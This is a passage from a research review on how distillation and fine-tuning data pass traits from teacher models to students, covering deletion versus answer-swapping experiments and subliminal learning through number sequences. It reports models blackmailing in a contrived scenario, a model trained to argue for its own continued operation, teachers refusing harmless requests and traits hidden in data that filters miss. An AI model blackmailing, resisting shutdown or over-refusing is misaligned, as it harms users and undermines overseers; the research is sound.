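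The other habit is denying true facts. In about 250 training examples, the answer corrects a false assumption in the question, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to deny real inventions too, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Deleting those examples reduced the false denials, but so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The 250 examples come from a dataset of about 11,000 that teaches the model to challenge users, and removing the whole dataset further lowered the background rate of denials. The students still rejected more than 90 per cent of the false claims in every version. Adding counterexamples may therefore be better than deleting the original examples when those examples teach something useful.

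Murray and colleagues observed these habits in the model after RL and traced them to SFT data. DPO and RL strengthened some habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them. The ablation experiments did not include DPO or RL, so it is unclear how much the deletions would change a finished model.

TURF traces a habit to a type of example, and often to a dataset, but not to the teacher that wrote it.

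### Deletion and general assistant habits

Rosser and Lee expected deletion to work for the general habits that SFT seems to teach. They ran a small version of Olmo 3's SFT stage, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model after midtraining. To save compute, they used a sample of 25,000 examples, about 1 per cent of the full dataset, and trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed.

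The researchers studied seven traits, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers to 100 questions for each trait. They then ranked the training examples with EK-FAC influence scores, activations, a probe and a judge, deleted the top 10 or 25 per cent, and retrained the model.

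For most traits, deleting the examples identified as responsible worked no better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the documents, or about 50, contain "valid" near a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet after the researchers deleted 2,500 highly ranked documents, the student validated feelings as often as before. For the both-sides habit, they also deleted progressively more of the examples that the judge ranked highest, but the habit weakened no faster than with random deletion.

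Deleting the examples that the probe ranked highest for references to ethical frameworks greatly reduced those references, but the resulting student also scored like the midtrained model on every other trait. The retraining had evidently failed to turn the model into an assistant. A fall in one trait is therefore weak evidence that the deleted examples were responsible for it, unless the student still behaves normally in other ways.

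Refusal was the exception, because deleting the examples ranked highest for it made the student refuse less. The probe and the judge worked best.

Rosser and Lee also trained a student on coding problems alone, and most of the general traits still appeared. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase. When they added the quarter of the full dataset that ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned. This is good evidence that those examples teach refusal, because coding data cannot replace them.

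They also stripped bold markers from the training data, but this did not reduce the share of answers that used bold. That result is less certain, because one reader reported that, in a quick replication attempt, removing bold from the right part of the data did help, and that the midtrained model already used bold in most of its answers.

The scoring methods could have been bad at finding the relevant examples. To check, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete and then retrained.

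| How the 6,000 deletions were chosen | Risky-advice examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

Three of the four methods clearly worked. The fourth, EK-FAC, beat random deletion by a margin small enough to be due to chance, since each rate comes from only 800 answers. EK-FAC also deleted more of the risky advice than activations did but reduced misalignment much less, so it matters which bad examples a method finds, not just how many. Paulo and colleagues saw the opposite in a mixture of good and bad career advice. EK-FAC separated the two less well than a harmfulness classifier, which did so almost perfectly, but deleting data by EK-FAC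 scores changed misalignment at least as much.

The control makes it unlikely that the judge and the probe are useless, but it is an easier problem. Half the data was harmful, all the harmful examples were about the same subject, and the number of deletions matched the number of harmful examples. A method that passes this test could still miss a cause that is spread across coding, mathematics and ordinary conversation.

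The results for Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 conflict less than they seem to. Goodfire reduced a loss of refusals in OLMo 2, and refusal was also the trait that Rosser and Lee could reduce. Deletion has worked best when a trait depends on a recognisable kind of example and the rest of the data does not also produce it. The habits that Murray and colleagues traced fit this pattern too. For more general traits, replacing the teacher's answers can work when deletion fails.

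### Spread through the data or learned earlier

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for the failures. SFT may teach these traits through weak signals in nearly all of the data, so that no small group of examples is responsible. Or the midtrained model may have already learned an assistant character with these traits, which almost any SFT data can elicit. In that case, deleting the examples that mention feelings would make little difference, because coding problems elicit the same character.

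Redundancy would make deletion ineffective even if the signals were strong. In the bad-advice experiments, Paulo and colleagues trained a model on only the most influential 1 per cent of the data (59 examples), repeated to keep the length of training the same. This produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset had caused. If the examples that teach a general trait are this redundant, deleting a quarter of the data could leave far more than enough to teach it.

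Several tests support the idea that SFT elicits a character the model has already learned. Only 14.5 per cent of the midtrained model's answers were usable as an assistant's, which could hide traits it already has. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, its results moved closer to the SFT student's on every trait. The difference disappeared for some traits, but a clear gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

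They also took answers from the official Olmo 3 Think SFT model, cut them off just before a trait appeared, and had both that model and the midtrained model continue them. For most traits, the two models continued similarly, so SFT probably had not taught those traits. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings.

This explanation does not easily account for validating feelings, which SFT apparently taught but which remained after the highest-ranked examples were deleted. Either much of the data taught it, or the scoring methods missed the examples responsible.

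To reduce the effect of earlier assistant data, Rosser and Lee repeated some of the experiments on a version of Olmo 3 from before midtraining. This model could hardly act as an assistant. Only 0.6 per cent of its answers were usable, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," did not help. After four times as much SFT as in the main experiments, it behaved as a coherent assistant with mostly the same traits.

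The researchers repeated the deletions for two traits: presenting both sides and validating feelings. Deletion worked somewhat better than on the midtrained model, especially for validating feelings when they removed 10 per cent of the data. Training on a narrow part of the data also reproduced less of the full student's behaviour. Both results suggest that midtraining had taught some of the assistant character. But students with weaker traits were often also worse assistants, so part of the apparent improvement in deletion may come from less successful training.

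Deletion was still less effective than the researchers had expected. Midtraining can't explain that, because this model had skipped it, so some of the traits may come from signals spread through the SFT data. Both explanations could be partly right. The small student is also a reason for caution, because only 49 per cent of its answers were usable, compared with 98 per cent for the official SFT model, and deletion might work differently after full training.

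A more direct test would delete the same kinds of examples from both midtraining and SFT. Olmo 3's developers used Tülu 3's instruction data in both stages, so deleting an example from the SFT set may leave a closely related example, or even a copy, in the midtraining data.

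## Comparing teachers and swapping their answers

Researchers learn little about a teacher by deleting examples if the rest of the data teaches the same trait. They can instead study the teacher itself. The simplest method is to measure a trait in one teacher, then test a student for it before and after training on that teacher's answers. This takes one training run and shows whether the student changed, but four studies from 2026 suggest that it is a poor way to tell what the student got from its teacher.

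### One teacher and one student

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to pass on the caution of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to three open models. They trained the open models on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts, in ten languages, designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o then judged the students' answers to 3,150 other such prompts. o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of these, and the table shows the percentages for the students.

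| Student | Before training | After all of o1-mini's answers | After its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on the safer model's answers made all three students less safe, although Llama's small change could be due to chance. A judge model classed 57 per cent of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33 per cent as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without doing harm. The last column shows a follow-up without the boundary answers, in which Llama and Qwen became safer than they were at the start. The follow-up used much less data, so part of the improvement might come from less training. But the students lost about as much ability in mathematics as before (Llama fell from 70 to 61 per cent on a school-level test), which suggests that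 the smaller dataset still changed them substantially.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that boundary answers confuse the student about what to refuse, that training magnifies the teacher's own few failures, and that narrow training makes the student forget its earlier safety training. Only the first two depend much on the teacher. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can also weaken a model's safeguards. No student in the main experiment trained on another model's answers to the same prompts, so the study can't show how much of the damage was particular to o1-mini.

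*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. Distilled models, which had learned to reason from a stronger teacher, scored 20.3 for toxic language on neutral prompts, against 17.7 for the ordinary models. They gave stereotyped answers 10.5 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent. They also refused 32 per cent of harmless questions about ethics, which the ordinary models almost never did. However, they protected privacy better. When the prompt included three examples that encouraged the model to disclose personal details, the distilled models did so 50 per cent of the time and the ordinary models 97 per cent.

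Kini and colleagues compared the students with ordinary models, not with their teachers, so the results don't show that the teachers stereotype more or respect privacy more. A student and the ordinary model may also have different starting points. For example, DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek R1 from a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct. The student's extra stereotyping could come from the teacher, from the mathematics model, or from not having had the ordinary model's instruction training.

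A student can also learn a skill without its teacher's restraint. In *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the skill is judging when differences between demographic groups matter. For example, they may matter when a Catholic diocese hires a director of religious education, but not when a company hires a software engineer. DeepSeek-Chat received the correct judgement for each of 4,800 training questions and wrote an explanation of it. Training on these explanations raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's accuracy from 39 to about 68 per cent.

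But on 435 of 1,624 test questions, or 26.8 per cent, the student's explanation was more harmful than the one it had given before training. For example, it might defend the diocese's preference by claiming that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. In 275 of the 435 cases, the new explanation worsened a harm already present in the old one, and in the other 160 it introduced a new harm. The teacher's explanations had the same kinds of harm in only 2.0 per cent of cases. The teacher had been instructed not to repeat hateful or violent content, which may partly explain its lower rate.

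Pan and colleagues then had the same teacher write safer explanations for the flagged questions and trained the student on those as well, which reduced the harmful cases to 119. The flagged questions came from the test set, so this result probably overstates how well the repair would work on new questions.

In *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the students hardly picked up a severe fault in their teachers. Each teacher was a copy of the student's starting model with a refusal direction added to its activations, which made it refuse almost everything. One declined to explain how to clean a showerhead, saying it could harm the user's health. Across four models, the teachers refused 95 to 100 per cent of 805 harmless instructions. The students refused 1.2 to 4.0 per cent, compared with 1.4 to 2.2 per cent for the starting models. The two Qwen students refused roughly twice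 as often as their starting models, but the counts rose only from about 18 to 32 and from about 11 to 22 of the 805.

The students did learn to handle harmful requests more safely. For example, the share of attacks that succeeded against Qwen2.5 7B fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per cent. Two features of the training could explain why the students didn't acquire the teacher's over-refusal. The training used only 100 prompts, all harmful, so it included no examples of the teacher refusing a harmless one. It also trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for only 50 tokens associated with refusing. Li and colleagues tested a version without the token restriction, but measured its effect on mathematics and coding, so it isn't clear which feature mattered more.

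Researchers can't predict a student's trait rate from its teacher's, and a change in the student doesn't show that the teacher had the trait. An experiment with one teacher can't separate the teacher's effect from the effects of further training in general, the chosen prompts and the student's earlier training. To isolate the teacher's effect, researchers need to replace its answers with another model's answers to the same prompts.

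### Same prompts, different teachers

Developers already compare teachers this way when choosing one, although they usually measure skill. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on a benchmark called CL-bench. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) found a similar result on programming tasks, where GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst teacher despite being the best model. Style carried over more directly than skill. In the CL-bench experiment, each student's reasoning was about as long as its teacher's.

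de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, applied the comparison to traits. They wanted a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to show concern for animals, and in a separate experiment to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote a first answer to every prompt. Then either GPT-4.1 or the student itself rewrote the answers so that the reasons for the trait were more explicit. GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the stronger trait in both experiments. The student's own rewrites preserved more of its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

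Rewrites by a stronger model, Sonnet-5, also lowered the GPQA score, while those by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own. Ability seems to depend on how closely the text resembles what the student would write, not on how capable the teacher is. This complicates any replacement test. If a new teacher's answers damage the student's abilities, a trait that depends on those abilities may disappear too, and the result will look like evidence that the trait came from the old teacher.

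### Seven reasons why filtering might fail

Google DeepMind published the most informative replacement study so far in June 2026, as an informal research update. Filtering SFT data often failed to remove unwanted traits. SFT data had seemed the natural place to remove them because the team had just found that SFT-only versions of Gemini scored much like the production models on safety tests. The team considered seven possible reasons for the failures, which the table lists in a different order.

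| Possible reason | Why the trait survives filtering | If another teacher answers the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | The filter misses faint versions of the trait, and the student generalises from them | It should go |
| Subliminal learning | Data from a teacher with the same initial weights carries the trait, even when the subject is unrelated | It should go |
| Persona learned in pretraining | The data tells the student that it is Gemini, and it fills in the rest from what it read about Gemini in pretraining | It should go |
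| Persona inferred from SFT | The student infers what kind of assistant would write all these answers, and that kind has the trait | It should go |
| Gaps in the prompts | The SFT prompts do not settle how to behave in the test, so the student falls back on pretraining | It should stay |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts make the student generalise strangely, whoever answers them | It should stay |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any SFT data would produce an assistant with the trait | It should stay |

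The last column assumes that the new teacher lacks the trait. It separates the four explanations in which the answers are the source of the trait from the three in which they are not, so swapping answers is a useful test.

Both persona explanations come from the persona selection model, a theory about how training shapes an assistant. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers. On this theory, further training works like a search for the character who would plausibly have written all of the training answers. Each answer gives a little evidence about that character, and the student takes on the whole character, including habits that no single answer shows. A filter that deletes every example of a habit would then do little, because the remaining answers would still point to the same character.

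The team studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and other models did not:

- Date confusion means doubting, in the reasoning or the answer, that the year really is 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for a summary of a document dated 2026.
- Blackmail is the share of rollouts in which the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- Negative emotion is the intensity of distress or frustration, from 0 to 10, when a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong.

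A judge model scored all three.

### From one training pipeline to another

The design needs two training pipelines that differ in their base model, prompts and answers. The first, for Gemini 3 Flash, produces the traits. The second, for Olmo 3, does not. The researchers then move from one towards the other a piece at a time:

1. Train Gemini's base model on Olmo's prompts with Olmo's original answers. If a trait remains, either pretraining fixed it or both sets of prompts leave the behaviour open.
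2. Train Gemini's base model on Olmo's prompts with answers from a Gemini model. If the trait remains, the prompts in Gemini's own SFT data are not needed to produce it.
3. If the trait disappears in the first experiment but remains in the second, the answers are responsible. Mix the two sets of answers in different ways to find out which ones matter.

A disappearance in the second experiment is harder to interpret. The cause might be Gemini's own prompts, or a difference between the answers in its original SFT data and those the Gemini teacher now writes.

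The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One set contained the original answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three sets, attempting each prompt once. The team then trained Gemini 3 Flash's base model on each set and gave the students and the three new teachers the same tests.

Date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the training answers. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and disappeared with Olmo's original answers. The scores of students taught by Kimi and GLM also rose and fell with their teachers' scores, so the result is unlikely to depend on some peculiarity of the Olmo answers. Neither pretraining nor the prompts can explain the difference, because the base model and prompts stayed the same and only the answers changed.

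However, the students scored consistently lower than their teachers on date confusion, and they scored higher on blackmail. The team took this as a sign that only some of a teacher's traits pass through a given set of prompts. The narrow form of subliminal learning is also a poor explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same weights.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher then made little difference. Something in Gemini's SFT data probably causes it, perhaps a gap in what the prompts cover or frustrated answers that only those prompts provoke. Pretraining also seems to contribute, since the assistant trained from Gemini's base model on Olmo's data showed clearly more negative emotion than the one trained from Olmo's base model on the same data.

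The three traits changed differently, which is evidence against the simplest persona explanation. If SFT had only taught the student that it was Gemini, and the student had then taken on everything it associated with Gemini, all three traits should have moved together.

Blackmail rates need a further check because a model can avoid blackmail by failing to notice the opportunity. Olmo almost never noticed it, so its lack of blackmail is weak evidence about its values. Gemini's base model noticed the opportunity slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers than after training on the other sets. But it also blackmailed least often when it did notice, so training on Olmo's answers changed more than the model's ability to understand the scenario.

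### Swapping and deleting the same prompts

To see how the traits depend on the amount of Gemini data, the team first used Gemini's answers for a random share of the prompts and Olmo's original answers for the rest. Date confusion rose roughly in proportion to Gemini's share. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to need less Gemini data. The team reads the gradual rise as mild evidence for a persona, since each Gemini answer would add a little more evidence about the character. But a straight line would also appear if only a few prompts mattered, because a random half of the Gemini answers includes about half of the important ones.

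The curves are more useful as a baseline. Swapping a random 7 per cent of the answers should change date confusion by roughly 7 per cent of the gap between the two students. If swapping the answers to a particular group of prompts has a larger effect than swapping the same number at random, that group has a disproportionate influence for its size.

The team found such a group for each trait. For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentions a date. The team did four runs.

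| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo's original | Present |
| None, prompts deleted | Olmo's original | Absent |
| Olmo's original | Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini | Present, almost as before |

The last two rows are the central result. Replacing Gemini's answers to 734 prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts hardly changed it. Blackmail showed the same pattern for the 540 prompts where either answer involves role-play. A developer who filtered out exactly the right prompts would have wrongly concluded that those prompts had nothing to do with the trait.

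The likely reason, as in the invented refusal case, is that deletion leaves the student to rely on what the other Gemini answers taught it, while replacement gives it hundreds of examples of an assistant that accepts the date. Those examples are probably enough to outweigh whatever the other 9,266 answers imply.

The team describes the 734 prompts as both sufficient and necessary for date confusion. The first row shows that they are sufficient, but they are necessary only in a special sense, because the last row shows the trait surviving without them. Gemini's answers about dates can produce the trait, and so can its answers to everything else, so the trait is overdetermined within a single teacher's data. The Olmo answers remove one of these causes and also act as counterexamples to the other, much like the questions about real inventions that reduced Tülu 3's false denials. Adding Olmo's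 answers about dates without removing Gemini's would test this interpretation directly.

Of the remaining explanations, the last row also slightly favours the persona inferred from SFT over the simplest kind of generalisation. A mild example of date confusion would presumably mention a date, and the team had deleted every prompt in which its judge model found one. Any mild examples left must have been of a broader kind, such as a general suspicion of what the user says. This evidence is weak because the judge may have missed some dates. The team doesn't choose between the two explanations and still cannot say which features of the data carry the trait.

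The team also tested three other groups of prompts: 210 where at least one teacher's answer was a refusal, 89 such prompts from the safety dataset WildGuardMix, and 2,327 where at least one answer mentioned that the situation might be a simulation. Neither these groups nor the role-play group affected date confusion by more than their size would predict. Almost all of these groups affected blackmail, especially when the team added a little Gemini data to Olmo's. Even the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1 per cent of the data, made blackmail more common.

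The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, and that the student learns this tendency from the role-play answers. The effect of the 89 refusals weakens this explanation, since refusing a harmful request is hardly role-play. Many kinds of Gemini answers may be able to produce blackmail, as the team also suggests, or noise in this test may make small groups look more important than they are. The explanation for date confusion is better supported because only one group stood out.

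### The analogy with activation patching

The team compares its method with activation patching, a way of finding which parts of a neural network matter for an output. Researchers run the network on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. An older approach sets the activations to zero, but this can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use, so the output may change for irrelevant reasons. Copying activations from another run keeps the state more natural and tests more clearly whether the difference between the two runs passes through that part.

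Researchers can replace any share of one teacher's answers with another's while keeping the prompts the same. Deleting prompts changes which subjects the student practises on, and deleting most of a dataset leaves so little that the student overfits. Replacing many answers at once helps when examples are redundant, because removing only a few then changes nothing. A swap also changes the student more than a deletion does, so its effect is easier to measure.

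Each swap takes a new training run, while patching a network takes only one more pass through it. Researchers can therefore test thousands of network parts but only a few groups of prompts, and they have to guess which groups are worth trying, as the DeepMind team did for most of its groups.

### How far the result goes

The study is preliminary. It covers one stage, three traits and students from one base model, and one of the traits did not follow the teacher. The blackmail scenario is artificial, so a lower score there may not mean better behaviour in ordinary use.

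Gemini 3.1 Pro was also a stand-in. The experiments show that a Gemini teacher can pass date confusion to Gemini 3 Flash's base model through Olmo's prompts, but not that Gemini 3 Flash acquired the trait that way in its original training, which used other prompts. The team hasn't run the experiment that would keep Gemini's SFT prompts and swap the answers, but says it would like to.

The Olmo answers came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and the experiments don't distinguish between them. Either teacher may have supplied most of the answers that counteracted date confusion. This matters little for removing the trait from Gemini, but an auditor choosing which teacher to use next time would have to test them separately.

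Even so, a developer who finds an unwanted trait and knows roughly which prompts bring it out should consider having another model answer those prompts before resorting to deleting them. The new answers can introduce other traits and, as the GPQA results suggest, may reduce the student's ability somewhat, so the developer needs to test the student fully afterwards. The same mechanism could also spread good traits. The team points out that once a teacher has acquired a behaviour, for instance through RL, it is comparatively easy to pass on to later models through SFT.

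### Extending the design to two stages

The DeepMind study varied the teacher at only one stage. The proposal below extends the study's logic to two stages, but the team has not tested it.

Suppose that teacher A answers the prompts in midtraining, teacher B answers those in SFT, and the finished student has the trait. Teacher C lacks the trait. The researcher trains one midtrained model on A's answers and another on C's, then puts each through SFT twice, once on B's answers and once on C's. This takes two midtraining runs and four SFT runs. The prompts stay the same throughout. The student taught by A and then B is the original, and the table gives the interpretation of the other three.

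| C replaces A only | C replaces B only | C replaces both | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait stays | Trait stays | Trait goes | Either teacher is enough |
| Trait goes | Trait stays | Trait goes | A taught the trait, and SFT left it in place |
| Trait stays | Trait goes | Trait goes | B is enough; A may have taught it too, if C's answers overrode A's |
| Trait goes | Trait goes | Trait goes | Both are necessary, or A taught it and C's answers overrode A's |
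| Trait stays | Trait stays | Trait stays | The source lies elsewhere, or C has the trait after all |

The third and fourth rows are uncertain because of the central DeepMind result. If Olmo's answers to 734 prompts can outweigh more than 9,000 answers from Gemini, C's answers in SFT may well outweigh what A taught in midtraining. A researcher who swapped only the SFT answers would then see the trait disappear and might conclude that B had caused it, when B had only left A's trait intact. The later the swap, the more likely it is to remove a trait that came from an earlier stage, so the trait's disappearance doesn't prove that the replaced teacher caused it.

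Testing the midtrained models before SFT would often show which teacher taught the trait. If the model midtrained on A's answers already has the trait and the one midtrained on C's does not, A taught it. When a midtrained model is too incoherent to test as an assistant, the researcher could add a run in which A writes the midtraining answers, C writes the SFT answers, and the SFT set omits the prompts most closely related to the trait. If the trait survives this run but not one with the full set of C's answers, C's answers to the omitted prompts were overriding it.

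Further training can also erase a trait without any such counterexamples. In experiments by de la Fuente and Conmy, a Qwen3-32B model learned from Claude's answers to reason in light of a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. Later SFT on harmless, unrelated data eroded the trait but not the model's abilities. Mixing such data in from the start preserved both the trait and the abilities. The trait also survived later SFT better if the model had first been midtrained on documents about the philosophy. In a two-stage experiment, then, training on C's answers might remove A's trait simply because it is further training. A second replacement teacher that lacks the trait and writes in a very different style would show whether the loss depends on C in particular, but a teacher that has the trait wouldn't help here.

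Midtraining and SFT often use related prompts, as they do for Olmo 3, so the researcher should also include a run that swaps the answers to all of these prompts in both stages. Adding deletion as a third option at each stage would show where the trait re-enters, and would require three midtraining runs and nine SFT runs.

If the second stage is preference optimisation, the researcher can replace only the chosen answers or both answers in each pair. Replacing only the chosen answers changes the teacher and the contrast within each pair at the same time. Replacing both keeps the two answers comparable, but they may differ from each other in length, tone or stance in ways the original two did not. A useful additional run would keep the original answers and reverse the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2.

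In an RL stage, the researcher can replace the judge and keep the prompts, since there are no teacher answers to swap. Each student should generate its own rollouts, because differences between the students' rollouts are part of the earlier teacher's effect.

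## Traits carried by data that never mentions them

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. Most tracing methods need a visible connection between the data and the trait, because a person, a judge model or a keyword search has to pick out the relevant examples. Swapping one teacher's answers for another's avoids this requirement, because the investigator doesn't need to know what in the answers carries the trait.

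### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the effect its name. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of numbers, and keep only the answers that contain nothing but numbers in a strict format.
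3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, without the owl prompt. This is the student.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The researchers also trained control students on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt, because training on any numbers might change a model's favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release on the published study, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the controls.

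More worrying traits passed in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Code and written reasoning about mathematics problems also carried traits. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in eight more fine-tuning tasks, each with its own control.

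Cloud and colleagues looked for signs of the traits in the data with prompted classifiers, by showing a model many examples at once, and by reading examples themselves, but none of these methods worked reliably. The judge model that found nearly all of the risky financial advice in Rosser and Lee's deletion experiment would therefore have had little evidence of such traits to detect. Rewriting the data doesn't reliably remove them either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrased data still passed on the trait in many configurations.

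The numbers passed on traits only between closely related models. Those from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed students trained from GPT-4.1 nano but not students trained from Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The published version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), says that traits transfer only if the two base models are the same or "behaviourally matched". Numbers that somehow suggested owls should have affected other models too, so the pattern must be specific to the model.

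An auditor can narrow down which teachers may have passed on a trait by checking which ones started from the same checkpoint as the student. Specialists that did, like Motif 3's, could have influenced the student through meaningless patterns in the data, while outside teachers like Olmo 3's are much less likely to have done so.

### Why imitation carries more than the data shows

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised case in which the student and teacher start with the same parameters. The teacher takes one small training step that gives it the trait. The student then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. The theorem shows that the student's step cannot move it away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training loss.

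The reason is easiest to see when the student minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let Δ be the teacher's step, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the chosen inputs respond to the parameters. The teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ, and the student's step towards them is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two steps is

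Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η · |JΔ|²

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points against the teacher's, whatever the inputs. The inputs affect only how much the two steps overlap.

An invented model with two parameters, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it. Both parameters start at 0. The model's liking for owls depends only on b, and the numbers it writes depend on a + 0.1b. Training the teacher to like owls raises its b to 1, which raises a + 0.1b by 0.1. A student trained to match the teacher's numbers will mostly raise a, which has the larger effect on them, but will also raise b to about 0.01. In a student of a different design, whose numbers depend on a − 0.1b, the same data would lower b by the same amount.

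In this example the student picks up only 1 per cent of the teacher's trait. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, and it covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It explains why a trait can pass through unrelated data, but it doesn't predict a rise from 12 to 60 per cent. Cloud and colleagues did show a large effect in a small image classifier, where a student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any digit images or any of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

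### A single direction in the activations

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific explanation for language models: the owl prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and fine-tuning builds a similar vector into the student. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction.

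The researchers measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the trait prompt, and the student's as the average difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Students hardly acquired the trait when the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but they did acquire it when the researchers replaced the teacher's prompt with the vector. Undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed over half of the trait. The vector is thus the main cause in these experiments, though the researchers acknowledge that it is not the only one.

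This account also predicts which traits will pass to the student. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5 7B. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the original model did not make it favour the animal, and students of those teachers didn't learn to favour it either. Across all 16 animals, the vector's effect on the original model and the teacher's effect on the student had a correlation of 0.75. An investigator who already suspects a particular teacher and trait could therefore start by adding the teacher's vector to the original model and checking for the trait, which requires no training run.

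This also explains why traits fail to transfer between unrelated models. Adding a trait vector changes which numbers a model chooses, and the change depends on that model's internals. Adding OLMo 3's own vectors for the same traits made it worse at predicting the numbers Qwen had written, so training an OLMo student on those numbers would not push it toward the vectors.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

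Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a method that trains only small matrices added to the model. The rank of these matrices limits how many independent directions the change can take. They found that a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no effect in three models trained with full fine-tuning. If this held generally, subliminal learning would matter little to developers who train all of a model's weights.

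Later experiments have weakened the claim. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, varied the rank, the learning rate and the amount of data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduced the rise and fall in transfer across ranks at a shared learning rate, but the pattern disappeared when each rank was trained at its best rate. Low ranks had seemed weak because they need a much higher rate. With tuned rates, transfer was strongest at low ranks and declined steadily as the rank rose.

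The decline in trait transfer at high LoRA ranks can be small. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), training on 100,000 number sequences raised the probability of answers that showed the trait by a typical factor of about 48 at rank 8 and 31 at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher still produced more images of cats than the original model did. Current evidence suggests that full fine-tuning weakens subliminal learning and often hides it, but doesn't rule it out. AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found that applying LoRA only to a model's early layers passes on animal preferences better than applying it to all layers.

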